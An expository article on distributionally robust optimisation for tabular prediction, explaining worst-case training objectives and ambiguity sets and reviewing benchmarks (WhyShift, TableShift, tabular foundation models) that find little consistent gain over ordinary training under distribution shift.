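# Distributionally robust optimisation on real tabular data: why worst-case training often gains little

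## How worst-case training works and what it promises

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for training predictive models that must work on data unlike their training data. Ordinary training minimises average loss on the training data. DRO instead considers a set of distributions around the training data and minimises the highest average loss on any of them. Control theory, econometrics and operations research have older versions of the idea. In machine learning, DRO appeals mainly as a defence against distribution shift, but benchmarks on real tabular data have mostly found little gain from it.

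DRO is meant for problems like a classifier losing accuracy on a different population, as in this census example. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 20,000 records from California to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. It used nine features, including education, occupation and weekly working hours. The task comes from *Retiring Adult* (2021), which built several prediction problems from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. The classifier was right 81.7% of the time on Californians but only 71.4% of the time on people in Puerto Rico.

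California is the source, the distribution that supplies the training data, and Puerto Rico is the target, the distribution on which the model is used. X denotes a person's recorded features and Y the outcome. A distribution over people then has two parts: how common each combination of features is, and how likely each outcome is given the features. If the share of graduates differs between California and Puerto Rico, that is an X-shift, also called covariate shift. If a graduate in a management job has a different chance of earning 50,000 dollars in Puerto Rico than a Californian with the same recorded features, that is a Y|X-shift. Liu and colleagues split the 10.3-point drop between the two and attributed 89% of it to Y|X-shift. When they added a column for English proficiency from the same survey, the drop shrank to 2.1 points, so a good part of the apparent difference in how features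 relate to income was probably due to a missing column.

In tabular data, each row represents a person, a loan or a hospital visit, and each column a recorded feature. Institutions base much of their consequential prediction on such data, and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) gives credit scoring and medical diagnosis as examples. The usual models are tree ensembles such as XGBoost and LightGBM, which add up the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) called tree ensembles the go-to tool for most practitioners and found that they outperformed neural networks on medium-sized tables.

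Boosted trees have since lost that lead. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, found recent neural networks level with or better than boosted trees, and found the same for tabular foundation models on small tables. A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on many tables. The versions listed in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) take the rows of a new table as context and predict without further gradient updates. DRO changes the training objective, so it cannot be applied to these models on a new table unless someone fine-tunes them.

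### The objective

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model and ℓ for its loss on one row, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Every row of the table counts equally, and so the result suits the source as the table happens to represent it. DRO replaces the average by a maximum over distributions:

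$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; X, Y)\big], \qquad \mathcal{P} = \{\,Q : d(Q, \hat{P}_n) \le r\,\}.$$

Here P̂ₙ is the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each training row, and 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, which many papers call the uncertainty set. The function d measures the distance between two distributions, and the radius r limits how far distributions in the set can be from P̂ₙ. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library, uses this template for 14 formulations, which differ mostly in the choice of d.

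The inner maximum can be pictured as an opponent's move. The modeller proposes a model, and the opponent picks the distribution in 𝒫 on which that model performs worst. This worst-case distribution depends on the model, so once the model improves on the rows the opponent has picked, the opponent turns to other rows.

In practice, the game is implemented as a loop. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) repeat three steps: they compute the current model's loss on every row, use bisection to find the row weights that maximise the weighted loss within the budget, and take one gradient step on that weighted loss. Solvers can find the optimum for linear models with convex losses, because the whole problem is then convex, but only approximate methods exist for neural networks and tree ensembles.

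When the radius r is zero, the set contains only the training data, so DRO becomes ERM. The effect of increasing r depends on d and differs a lot between families of sets.

(There is also an older family that uses no such distance. It admits every distribution whose mean and covariance are close to those of the data. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, object that such a set contains distributions nothing like the data even when the tolerances are almost zero, and most current work has moved to distances.)

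### Sets that reweight rows

An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions through the ratio of their densities:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \int f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right) dP,$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Where Q and P agree the ratio is 1 and the contribution is nothing. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) writes φ for f, and defines the set as every distribution whose divergence from a reference distribution is at most r.

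In a table, each row gets a multiplier w, and the multipliers average 1, so a row with w = 2 counts double. The divergence is the average of f(w) over the rows, where f sets the penalty for each multiplier, and the opponent may choose any multipliers that keep this average within r. The chi-squared divergence uses f(w) = ½(w − 1)², which penalises large multipliers heavily. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(w) = w log w − w + 1, which grows more slowly, so the opponent can put more weight on a few rows with very high loss.

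Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α only caps the weights, so the opponent can multiply any row's weight by up to 1/α without penalty. To maximise the loss, the opponent puts all the weight on the rows with the highest losses. CVaR is therefore the average loss over the worst-off fraction α of the data.

Take a table of four rows on which some model has losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3. The average is 0.5, and this is the number that ERM tries to lower. At α = 0.5 the opponent may double any row. Doubling the last two uses up all the weight, and the CVaR is (0.4 + 1.3)/2 = 0.85. At α = 0.25 the cap is 4, everything lands on the last row, and the CVaR is 1.3. At α = 1 the cap is 1 and the opponent can do nothing. The other reweighting sets treat the same four losses more gently:

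| Set | Multipliers on the four rows | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only (ERM) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| Chi-squared, r = 0.1125 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.8 | 0.725 |
| KL, r ≈ 0.137 | 0.59, 0.65, 0.80, 1.96 | 0.76 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.85 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1.30 |

CVaR can also be read as a guarantee about subpopulations, which explains much of its appeal. Duchi and Namkoong show that the set at level α consists of every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the source. A model with a low CVaR at α = 0.1 therefore has a low average loss on every tenth of the population, including tenths that nobody has named and no column identifies. Duchi and Namkoong also show that f-divergence sets in general correspond to worst-case mixtures of CVaRs at different levels.

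The opponent reweights whole rows, features and outcome together, so it can imitate a Y|X-shift as well as an X-shift. In an invented example, 70% of the managers in a Californian table earn over 50,000 dollars, compared with 40% in Puerto Rico. Multiplying the weights of the Californian high earners by 4/7 and those of the low earners by 2 reproduces the Puerto Rican share, and 2 is the largest multiplier that CVaR at α = 0.5 allows. But CVaR also allows doubling the weights of any other half of the table, and the set doesn't identify which reweighting resembles Puerto Rico.

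Reweighting cannot produce a row that is not in the table. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes this a main criticism of sets such as the KL and chi-squared ones, which exclude every distribution that puts weight where the reference distribution has none. If no Californian in the table has a certain mix of occupation, hours and schooling, no choice of radius will prepare the model for a Puerto Rican who has it.

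### Sets that move rows, and sets made of named groups

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. It is the smallest possible total of mass multiplied by distance moved, where distance is measured between records. If the limit on the Wasserstein distance is r, the opponent can move every row by r, or move a quarter of the rows by 4r and leave the rest unchanged. For example, it might change a person's working week from 40 hours to 37. In some variants, it can also change the outcome.

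*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes. At radius zero, the set contains only the empirical distribution, and the method is ordinary sample-average training. Once the radius is at least the greatest distance between any two possible records, the worst-case distribution can put all its mass on the single worst possible record, and DRO becomes classical robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities.

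A Wasserstein set can include distributions with records that the table lacks, but the user must define the distance between records. This is harder for a census table than for an image, where changing every pixel slightly gives nearly the same picture. It is much less obvious how many years of schooling equal one change of occupation, and the worst-case distribution depends on the answer. Duchi and Namkoong, defending their own f-divergence sets, point out that the computation is also heavier and that tractable forms of the Wasserstein problem exist only under restrictive conditions.

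Group DRO gives the opponent far less freedom. The modeller names groups in advance, by sex for instance, and the set consists of all mixtures of those groups. Since the loss of a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses, the worst mixture is always the worst single group, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; X, Y) \mid \text{group } g\big].$$

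If the first and last of the four rows above form one group and the middle two another, the group losses are 0.7 and 0.3. The worst case is then 0.7, compared with 0.85 for CVaR at α = 0.5. The opponent can no longer single out the two worst rows, because rows within a group keep their relative weights. The protection therefore depends entirely on the group labels. Liu and colleagues used sex as the label for the census tasks in their benchmark and hour of the day for the traffic tasks. Neither label has an obvious connection to the differences between California and Puerto Rico.

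*Week 2* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Namkoong's course, illustrates DRO with a population of young and old people in unknown proportions, where training considers different mixing ratios. The example suits group DRO and cases where the real shift is a change of proportions. It can mislead a little for the other sets, because the worst case there may shift the data in directions that correspond to no recognisable group of people.

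### Two different promises

People have recommended DRO for two purposes, which call for different radii. Blanchet and colleagues describe them in terms of two gaps. The first is between the sample and the population it came from, which leads to overfitting. The second is between that population and the one the model is later used on, which is distribution shift proper.

The gap between sample and population shrinks as the table grows, so a radius meant to cover it should shrink too. For f-divergence sets, Duchi and Namkoong scale the radius as a constant divided by n, the number of rows. The worst-case loss on the sample then gives a confidence bound for the loss on the source population. For Wasserstein sets, the classical scaling is n to the power −1/max(2, d), where d is the number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the radius for a table with ten numerical columns takes about a thousand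 times as many rows. Later work recovers a rate of 1/√n for linear models and some other structured cases. As the table grows and the radius shrinks, DRO approaches ERM, and for several sets it comes close to ERM with a familiar regularisation penalty.

Twenty million Californian records would describe California very accurately, but they would not reduce the difference between California and Puerto Rico. To guard against such a shift, the radius has to stay fixed as the sample grows, at a size that reflects how different the target might be. That size cannot be worked out from the number of records.

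In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing generalisation bounds for DRO require a radius that vanishes as n grows, which "effectively positions DRO as a tool for mitigating overfitting". Results with a fixed radius mostly bound the worst-case loss over all distributions within that radius, rather than the loss on any particular target. A reader hoping to apply a DRO theorem to the Puerto Rican case should therefore first check whether its radius shrinks with n or stays fixed.

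Neither promise covers bad data. Methods from robust statistics, a separate field with a similar name, are designed to limit the influence of outliers and recording errors already in the sample. DRO does nearly the reverse. A row with a mistyped income has a high loss under any sensible model, so the opponent will give it extra weight.

### What the guarantee covers

For the fixed radius the guarantee is short. Let θ* be the model that DRO selects. If the target Q lies in the ambiguity set, then

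$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta^*)] \;\le\; \max_{Q' \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\ell(\theta^*)].$$

The loss on the target is at most the worst-case loss, by the definition of a maximum. Duchi and Namkoong say that this holds "evidently". DRO chooses a model with the smallest such upper bound in its class.

The guarantee requires the set to contain the true distribution. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that when the data are continuous, a KL set around the empirical distribution contains the true distribution with probability zero, because it holds only distributions on the rows already seen. A Wasserstein set of the right size can contain it. For f-divergences, the guarantee therefore applies to a set centred on the distribution that generated the source data, and needs an added allowance for estimating from a sample. This allowance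 grows for broader f-divergence sets, which admit more extreme reweighting, and Duchi and Namkoong prove that these sets can make the estimate converge more slowly than the usual 1/√n rate.

The inequality also holds for every other model, including the one from ERM. The Californian classifier errs on 18.3% of Californians. If its loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, reweighting that can at most double any row's weight can raise the error rate to at most 36.6%. Ordinary training therefore already comes with a bound of 36.6% on every target in the CVaR set at α = 0.5. The observed error in Puerto Rico was 28.6%, which is below the bound, though that alone does not show that Puerto Rico lies in the set. DRO could lower the 36.6% bound, but the guarantee does not establish whether it would also lower the error in Puerto Rico.

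The four-row table shows that the guarantee can hold even when the robust model does much worse than the ordinary one on the target. Suppose ERM picks a model with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3, and CVaR training at α = 0.5 picks one with losses 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The robust model has a higher average loss, 0.6 against 0.5, but a lower CVaR, 0.7 against 0.85. If the target consists entirely of people like those in the last two rows, the robust model's average loss is 0.15 lower. If it consists of people like those in the first two, the robust model has a loss of 0.5 and the ordinary one 0.15. Both targets lie in the ambiguity set, and the guarantee holds for both because the robust model's average loss never exceeds 0.7 on any target in the set.

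Duchi and Namkoong write that for shifts other than the worst case, the DRO formulation "prima-facie does not guarantee better performance" than ERM. For Wasserstein sets, Li and colleagues formalise the trade-off with upper bounds on each method's excess loss in the target. The ERM bound grows with the distance between source and target. The DRO bound grows instead with the distance from the target to the nearest member of the set, which is zero once the set covers the target, but it also includes a penalty that rises with the radius. If the radius is too small, the target lies outside the set, and if it is too large, the model guards against shifts that never occur. Because these are upper bounds, a smaller bound for DRO does not guarantee a smaller loss.

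In a simulation with the right kind of shift, worst-case training works as intended. Duchi and Namkoong drew 100 training points with five features, labelled them with a linear rule and flipped a tenth of the labels. They then tested the models on data labelled by rules rotated increasingly far from the original (a Y|X-shift, since the distribution of the features stayed the same). ERM had the lowest average loss with no rotation, but the order reversed under large rotations, where the model with the broadest ambiguity set did best.

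In those experiments, the researchers knew how the data would shift. On a real table, the modeller has to choose the divergence and the radius beforehand, and Duchi and Namkoong call a general theory of that choice an open question. They offer two rules of thumb. One is to split the training data into five groups by the value of the outcome and keep the setting that does best on the worst held-out group. The other is to tune on a small extra sample from a population known to fare worse than average. Both use differences within the available data as a stand-in for the difference between source and target. In his slides, Namkoong states the underlying assumption more bluntly as "Hope the worst-case distribution captures real shifts".

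## Tests on data from another place or time

The most direct test of DRO against distribution shift is to train a model on data from one state, city or year and score it on data from another. In 2023, researchers ran this test at scale in two benchmarks, TableShift and WhyShift (the source of the California and Puerto Rico example). DRO had no consistent advantage in either benchmark, or in a 2025 revision of WhyShift that covered about twice as many methods. In 2026, researchers extended the tests to tabular foundation models, and one group fine-tuned such a model with a DRO objective.

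### WhyShift

Liu and colleagues built WhyShift because the usual tabular tests seemed to contain little of the shift that would call for a new training method. Many of those tests compare demographic groups within one table. To measure how much was at stake in them, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group (white men, for instance) and scored it on the smallest (non-white women). They then computed the relative regret,

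$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y, f_P(X))]}{\min_{f}\, \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y, f(X))]} - 1,$$

where f_P is the model trained on the source P, Q is the target, and the minimum runs over models of the same type. A regret of zero means that no model of that type could do better on the target, even one trained on the target's own data. In five popular demographic comparisons the regret was small. Between places it could be much larger, so a better training method at least had something to gain there.

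The 2023 version has five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars, has recently changed address, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of traffic accidents in the United States and whether a taxi ride lasts more than half an hour. The tables have 7 to 47 features and about 300,000 to 1.6 million rows. Liu and colleagues made 22 settings from them, each with one source and one or more possible targets, and picked seven source–target pairs for the main comparison. Six of these shifts occur naturally. They created the seventh by splitting Californians into two groups at age 25 and resampling so that the younger group made up 80% of the source and the older group 80% of the target.

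Five of the 22 methods were forms of DRO: CVaR, chi-squared, outlier-resistant versions of both, and group DRO. All five trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward neural network. The ordinary methods were an MLP, logistic regression, a support vector machine and three tree ensembles (random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM). The other eleven methods are designed for imbalanced data or fairness, and Liu and colleagues ran them on top of XGBoost where they could.

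Liu and colleagues tried 200 configurations of each method per source–target pair. DRO's search space contained every combination of the network's settings with DRO's own, so 200 trials covered it more thinly. They then kept the configuration with the best accuracy on held-out data from the source. This rule is realistic because a modeller who turns to DRO usually has no labelled data from the target. It also favours DRO models that are close to ERM, because a small radius is normally the safest choice for accuracy on the source.

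The table below lists the seven pairs. The third column shows how much accuracy the best XGBoost model lost from source to target. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy, across all configurations of the 22 methods, that is explained by a linear fit on source accuracy.

| Source → target | Outcome | Points lost by XGBoost | R² | DRO methods on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 0.191 | Behind |
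| Mississippi → Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 0.371 | Competitive |
| New York City → Bogotá | Length of taxi ride | 16.1 | 0.511 | Competitive |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public insurance | 16.5 | 0.379 | Behind |
| California → Oregon | Severity of accident | 21.6 | 0.038 | Behind |
| New York State, 2010 → 2017 | Public insurance | 6.4 | 0.749 | Behind |
| Younger → older Californians | Income | 11.2 | 0.841 | Competitive |

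DRO kept up on three pairs and fell behind on four, and it's hard to see what the three have in common. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy lost in two of them, Hawaii and Bogotá, to a Y|X-shift, but none of the loss in the third, older Californians. They also attribute most of the loss in Puerto Rico to a Y|X-shift, and DRO did poorly there. They suggest that the opponent perturbs the training distribution without any information about the target, so DRO succeeds only if the perturbation happens to suit the target.

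Tree ensembles were competitive on six of the seven pairs. But they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as the other methods did, so their higher scores on the target may just reflect a better fit to the source. The methods for imbalance and fairness, many of which also reweight or resample rows, showed no clear improvement over plain XGBoost.

The low R² values mean that source accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a radius. From California to Oregon, source accuracy accounts for about 4% of the variation in target accuracy, so picking a configuration for use in Oregon by its accuracy in California is close to picking one at random.

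On the Puerto Rican pair, Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the configuration with the smallest differences between subgroups, or the one with the best result on its worst subgroup. Neither rule made a significant difference when the validation data came from California. They then tried an "oracle" rule, which picks the configuration with the best accuracy on labelled validation data from Puerto Rico, and both DRO and the tree ensembles improved notably. Some of the 200 DRO configurations therefore suited Puerto Rico, but there was no way to identify them from the Californian data. It is less clear that DRO itself caused the gain, because choosing the best of 200 models on the target helps most where results vary widely between configurations, as DRO's did.

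Accuracy can also be a misleading score. In the income data, 58.9% of Californians fall below the 50,000-dollar line, compared with 89.4% of Puerto Ricans. A rule that predicts a low income for everybody would be right about 89% of the time in Puerto Rico, 18 points better than the XGBoost model trained on Californian data. Any method that pushed predictions downwards would therefore gain accuracy there without learning anything about Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues also report macro-F1, which scores each outcome separately and averages the two. Predicting a low income for everybody would do badly on that measure.

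These results date from 2023, and the August 2025 revision by Liu and colleagues replaces them with a larger set covering 8 datasets, 172 distribution pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. The earlier version described DRO as sensitive to its configuration and competitive on some pairs. Liu and colleagues now find that robust methods perform no better than ordinary ones, and in explaining why, they put more weight on the type of model and the tuning than on the ambiguity set. Because every DRO method in the 2023 version ran on an MLP, its comparisons of DRO with XGBoost mix the effect of the objective with the effect of the model.

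### TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, by Josh Gardner, Zoran Popović and Ludwig Schmidt, covers more kinds of data, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy, health care and voting. Three tasks hold out a geographic region for testing, and one holds out schools. Most of the rest hold out a category of person or institution, such as patients with a certain type of insurance. None of the 15 holds out a later year.

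In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including three DRO variants (chi-squared, CVaR and group DRO) that again all used an MLP. Their group DRO treated the training domains themselves as the groups, a better-motivated choice than WhyShift's. In a task that holds out one region, group DRO therefore minimises the loss on the worst of the remaining regions. The held-out region is still outside the ambiguity set unless it resembles a mixture of the others. Group DRO also requires at least two training domains, which only 10 of the 15 tasks have.

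The other methods were an MLP, three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), five neural networks designed for tables, an adversarial method for changes in the outcome's frequency, and six "domain generalisation" methods, which try to learn patterns that hold across all training domains. Each got 100 tuning trials, with a search program using earlier results to choose the next trial. Gardner and colleagues chose among the trials by accuracy on validation data from the source, as in WhyShift.

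No method consistently beat the boosted trees on the target. This result is stronger because the selection of tasks was unfavourable to trees. Gardner and colleagues included a task only if well-tuned standard models showed a statistically significant gap between source and target. A task was therefore more likely to be included if trees did badly on it by chance, which should have helped the other methods in the comparison.

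The gaps varied widely. The best tuned boosted-tree model lost 34.5 points of accuracy when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. For the three regional tasks, the losses were 2.6 points (voting), 2.4 points (food stamps) and 1.3 points (income). These regional losses are much smaller than those in WhyShift, where Liu and colleagues chose pairs to cover a wide range of Y|X-shifts. In many studies, even the gain from eliminating a 1.3-point loss would be hard to tell from noise.

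There was weak evidence that several of the robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but they did so by losing accuracy on the source without gaining any on the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ERM scores 84% on the source and 77% on the target, while a robust method scores 80% and 76%. The robust method cuts the gap from seven points to four but is less accurate on both. Gardner and colleagues found a similar pattern for the robustness and domain generalisation methods as a group, averaged over the ten tasks on which every method could run. A report that DRO "reduces the performance drop" is therefore hard to interpret without the target accuracy.

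In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.81) between source and target accuracy across all tasks and models, whereas in WhyShift, Liu and colleagues found weak fits on most of their source-target pairs. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group pooled. The TableShift correlation covers 15 tasks, and an easy task tends to be easy in both places, which produces a correlation even if the ranking of models within each task is haphazard. Each R² value in WhyShift covers configurations within a single pair. These within-pair figures are the relevant ones for somebody choosing between an ordinary and a robust model for one target.

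Gardner and colleagues also found that the gap was larger where the share of positive outcomes changed more (correlation 0.71). Source accuracy and this change together accounted for over 99% of the variance in target accuracy. Methods designed for this kind of change, including group DRO with the outcomes as groups, did not remove the gap and often lowered accuracy on both source and target.

Using a plain MLP may have put DRO at a disadvantage. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and made a first attempt at combining robust losses with stronger tabular networks. Their overall findings did not change, though they call for a more extensive evaluation.

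### Regression tasks and later years

Both benchmarks consist of classification tasks. *Wild-Tab* (2023) extended the comparison to regression. It tested ten methods for generalising to new distributions on three industrial datasets, from areas such as weather prediction and power consumption. Performance dropped markedly on unseen distributions, and ERM did about as well as the specialised methods. This agrees with the classification results, but three datasets are few, and the finding concerns generalisation methods broadly more than DRO.

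There is less evidence on shifts over time than on shifts between places. WhyShift's main comparison includes one shift over time, New York State from 2010 to 2017, and DRO did poorly on it. This shift caused the smallest loss of accuracy of the seven and was mainly an X-shift, so one might have expected a reweighting method such as DRO to do well.

*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) reports that neural networks for tables often perform worse when the data contain trends and periodic patterns over time, and traces part of the problem to how researchers split the data for training and validation. For example, if the validation rows come at random from the same years as the training rows, the model is never tuned on a later year. The 2023 benchmarks ran DRO on neural networks with validation data from the source distribution, so the split,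 as well as the objective, may contribute to a poor result on a later year.

### Tabular foundation models

The 2023 comparisons predate most tabular foundation models, which might perform better under distribution shift even without DRO. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks. They ran each model in its default configuration with five random seeds.

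Only the voting task involves a change of place. Models are trained on about 37,500 respondents from outside the American South (the source) and tested on about 23,100 Southerners (the target). Two of the nine models, TabFM and LimiX, needed too much computation for a table of this size. Six of the other seven had an AUC between 0.88 and 0.90 on the source, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random voter above a random non-voter. AUC fell only slightly in the South for all seven. Across the three tasks, models that did better on the source also tended to do better on the target. Loza and colleagues conclude that foundation models have no inherent robustness advantage.

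That conclusion needs some care. The study includes no tree ensembles or DRO, so it can't show how foundation models compare with either. It does compare models by type of pretraining data, but the grouping is unreliable because Loza and colleagues count TabFM among models pretrained on real tables and elsewhere describe its training data as synthetic. They also state that every model did worse on every target, but their comparison of gaps includes some negative ones.

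The study is useful for a different reason, its choice of AUC. The boosted trees in TableShift lost 22.6 points of accuracy on the home-loan task, where the target consists of applicants at a different level of estimated credit risk. The largest AUC gap that Loza and colleagues report on any task is 0.060. The models differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But plausibly the models still ranked applicants quite well after the shift, and lost accuracy because the cut-off between "will repay" and "won't repay" was wrong for the new population. The Puerto Rican figures suggest something similar. If so, moving the cut-off could repair part of what these benchmarks count as a failure of robustness, given an estimate of how common the outcome is in the target.

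Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) test DRO and foundation models together in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. TabPFN, the model they mainly use, predicts a new row's outcome by distributing attention over the training rows. The probability of an outcome is the share of attention that falls on rows with that outcome. They retrain only a small component that controls how a new row distributes its attention, with 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total.

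They tried two ambiguity sets. The first is group DRO with groups that the method finds by clustering the model's internal representations of the rows within each outcome. The second uses several subsets of the training data as alternative contexts for TabPFN, which predicts somewhat different outcome probabilities for the same person from each one. The opponent may mix these predictions within a limit and also move the features within a Wasserstein-type limit.

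Kim and colleagues test income prediction in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, with three transfers between states and three runs within a single state. They sort people into four groups by a yes-or-no attribute and by whether their income is high or low. They report the average accuracy over the four groups and the accuracy on the worst group, each averaged over several attributes. Unlike plain accuracy, both measures count a rare group as much as a common one.

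Averaged over the three transfers, XGBoost and unmodified TabPFN tied at 78.2% mean group accuracy, with an ordinary MLP at 77.2%. Group DRO on TabPFN reached 78.5% and the multi-source version 79.2%. The differences were larger for the worst group: 64.3% for XGBoost, 64.2% for TabPFN, 68.3% for group DRO and 71.9% for the multi-source version. Fine-tuning TabPFN with the ordinary average loss barely changed either figure, so the gain seems to come from the objective. GEORGE, an older method, also applies group DRO to groups it finds by clustering, but without a foundation model. It did much worse. Its mean group accuracy was 73.6%, and its worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, about the same as the ordinary MLP's 62.6%.

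This is DRO's best result in any of the tests between places. But comparing the transfers with the runs within each state makes it look less like protection against a change of place. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Trained on → tested on | XGBoost | TabPFN | TabPFN, group DRO | TabPFN, multi-source DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona → Arizona | 59.0 | 59.9 | 70.4 | 69.3 |
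| Arizona → Massachusetts | 62.0 | 61.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Michigan → Michigan | 62.8 | 63.5 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| Michigan → Arizona | 59.0 | 59.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| Massachusetts → Massachusetts | 76.4 | 77.0 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Massachusetts → Michigan | 72.0 | 71.9 | 66.4 | 70.5 |

Whether DRO helps here depends on which state supplied the training data. With training data from Arizona or Michigan, both versions raise worst-group accuracy by roughly 8 to 12 points, whether the test data come from the same state or another. With training data from Massachusetts, both lower it in either case. Group DRO's average gain over TabPFN is about the same within states (4.3 points) as between them (4.2 points), so it gives no extra benefit when the state changes. The multi-source version gains more between states (7.7 points) than within them (4.4 points), which is some evidence that it helps with the change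 of state.

The likely explanation is the balance of outcomes in the training data. Liu and colleagues report that 53% of people in Massachusetts fall below the income line in the same survey, which is closer to an even split than in any other state they list. Ordinary training on such data already gives high and low earners about equal weight. Where low earners are the clear majority, ordinary training gives high earners too little weight, and a method that raises worst-group accuracy corrects this. One comparison in the table supports this explanation. An XGBoost model trained in Massachusetts has a worst-group accuracy of 72.0% in Michigan, compared with 62.8% for one trained in Michigan itself. The Massachusetts model probably scores higher because its training data is more balanced, not because that data is more informative about Michigan.

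Kim and colleagues repeated the group DRO version on four other foundation models. Worst-group accuracy on the transfers rose by between 2.2 and 7.2 points, and mean group accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.4, so the effect is not limited to one model. These results do not show how plain accuracy, the measure in the 2023 benchmarks, would change. It often falls when a method gives more weight to a minority outcome.

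### One target is not the worst case

All of these tests score a model on particular targets, whereas the DRO guarantee concerns the highest loss over a whole set. Let θ_E be the model from ERM, θ_D the model from DRO, and Q_E the distribution in the ambiguity set on which the ERM model does worst. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_E}[\ell(\theta_E)] = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta_E)] \;\ge\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta_D)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_E}[\ell(\theta_D)].$$

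The equality is the definition of Q_E. The first inequality holds because DRO picks the model with the smallest maximum loss, and the second because the loss on any one member of the set cannot exceed the maximum. DRO is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as ERM on Q_E, the ERM model's worst case, provided that both methods choose from the same class of models and the optimisation finds the true minimum. The guarantee does not extend to any other distribution, and Puerto Rico is extremely unlikely to be Q_E.

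So worst-case training's failure in Puerto Rico and its success in Hawaii neither contradict nor confirm the theory. The guarantee also applies to the training loss, usually a smooth function of the predicted probabilities, while the benchmarks mostly count correct and incorrect predictions, so a model can have a lower worst-case loss and still make more errors.

Researchers could test the guarantee by reweighting held-out source rows within the uncertainty set and checking the highest loss. DRO ought to pass, apart from sampling and optimisation errors, but the result would be of little use to someone deploying a model in Puerto Rico. A more informative compromise is to test on many real targets and look at the worst result. The census tasks in WhyShift allow this, since a model trained on one state can be tested on up to 50 others.

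In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk on the later WhyShift work, Namkoong reports worst-state performance as part of an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. He calls DRO unreliable "even for worst-state performance" when predicting income and public health insurance, although DRO with a KL set did improve the worst-state result on the insurance task. Evaluating DRO on the wrong target doesn't explain these results, because people recommend it for cases like the worst state. However, fifty states are a tiny sample from an ambiguity set, and all of them may be far from its worst member.

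The benchmarks also share much of their source data. Five of the seven main pairs in WhyShift come from the American Community Survey, as do TableShift's public-policy tasks and all of the transfers by Kim and colleagues. The largest omission is in medicine, where neither benchmark tested DRO on a model trained in one hospital and used in another. The 2023 version of WhyShift has no medical data, and the hospital tasks in TableShift hold out types of insurance, routes of admission or lengths of stay rather than hospitals.

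## Tests on the worst-served subgroup

A subgroup of the training population is a fairer target for DRO than another state. Puerto Rico may lie outside every ambiguity set built from Californian records, but any subgroup of Californians lies inside once the radius is large enough. If the subgroup makes up a share p of the table, the opponent can turn the table into that subgroup by multiplying the weights of its rows by 1/p and dropping all the others. CVaR allows this whenever α is no larger than p. For the two divergences, the radius must be at least

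$$r_{\chi^2} = \frac{1-p}{2p}, \qquad r_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log\frac{1}{p},$$

which comes to 4.5 and 2.3 for a tenth of the table.

Performance on the worst group is also close to what DRO optimises. They differ because researchers again report accuracy rather than the training loss, and because CVaR also guards against high loss on unnamed subgroups.

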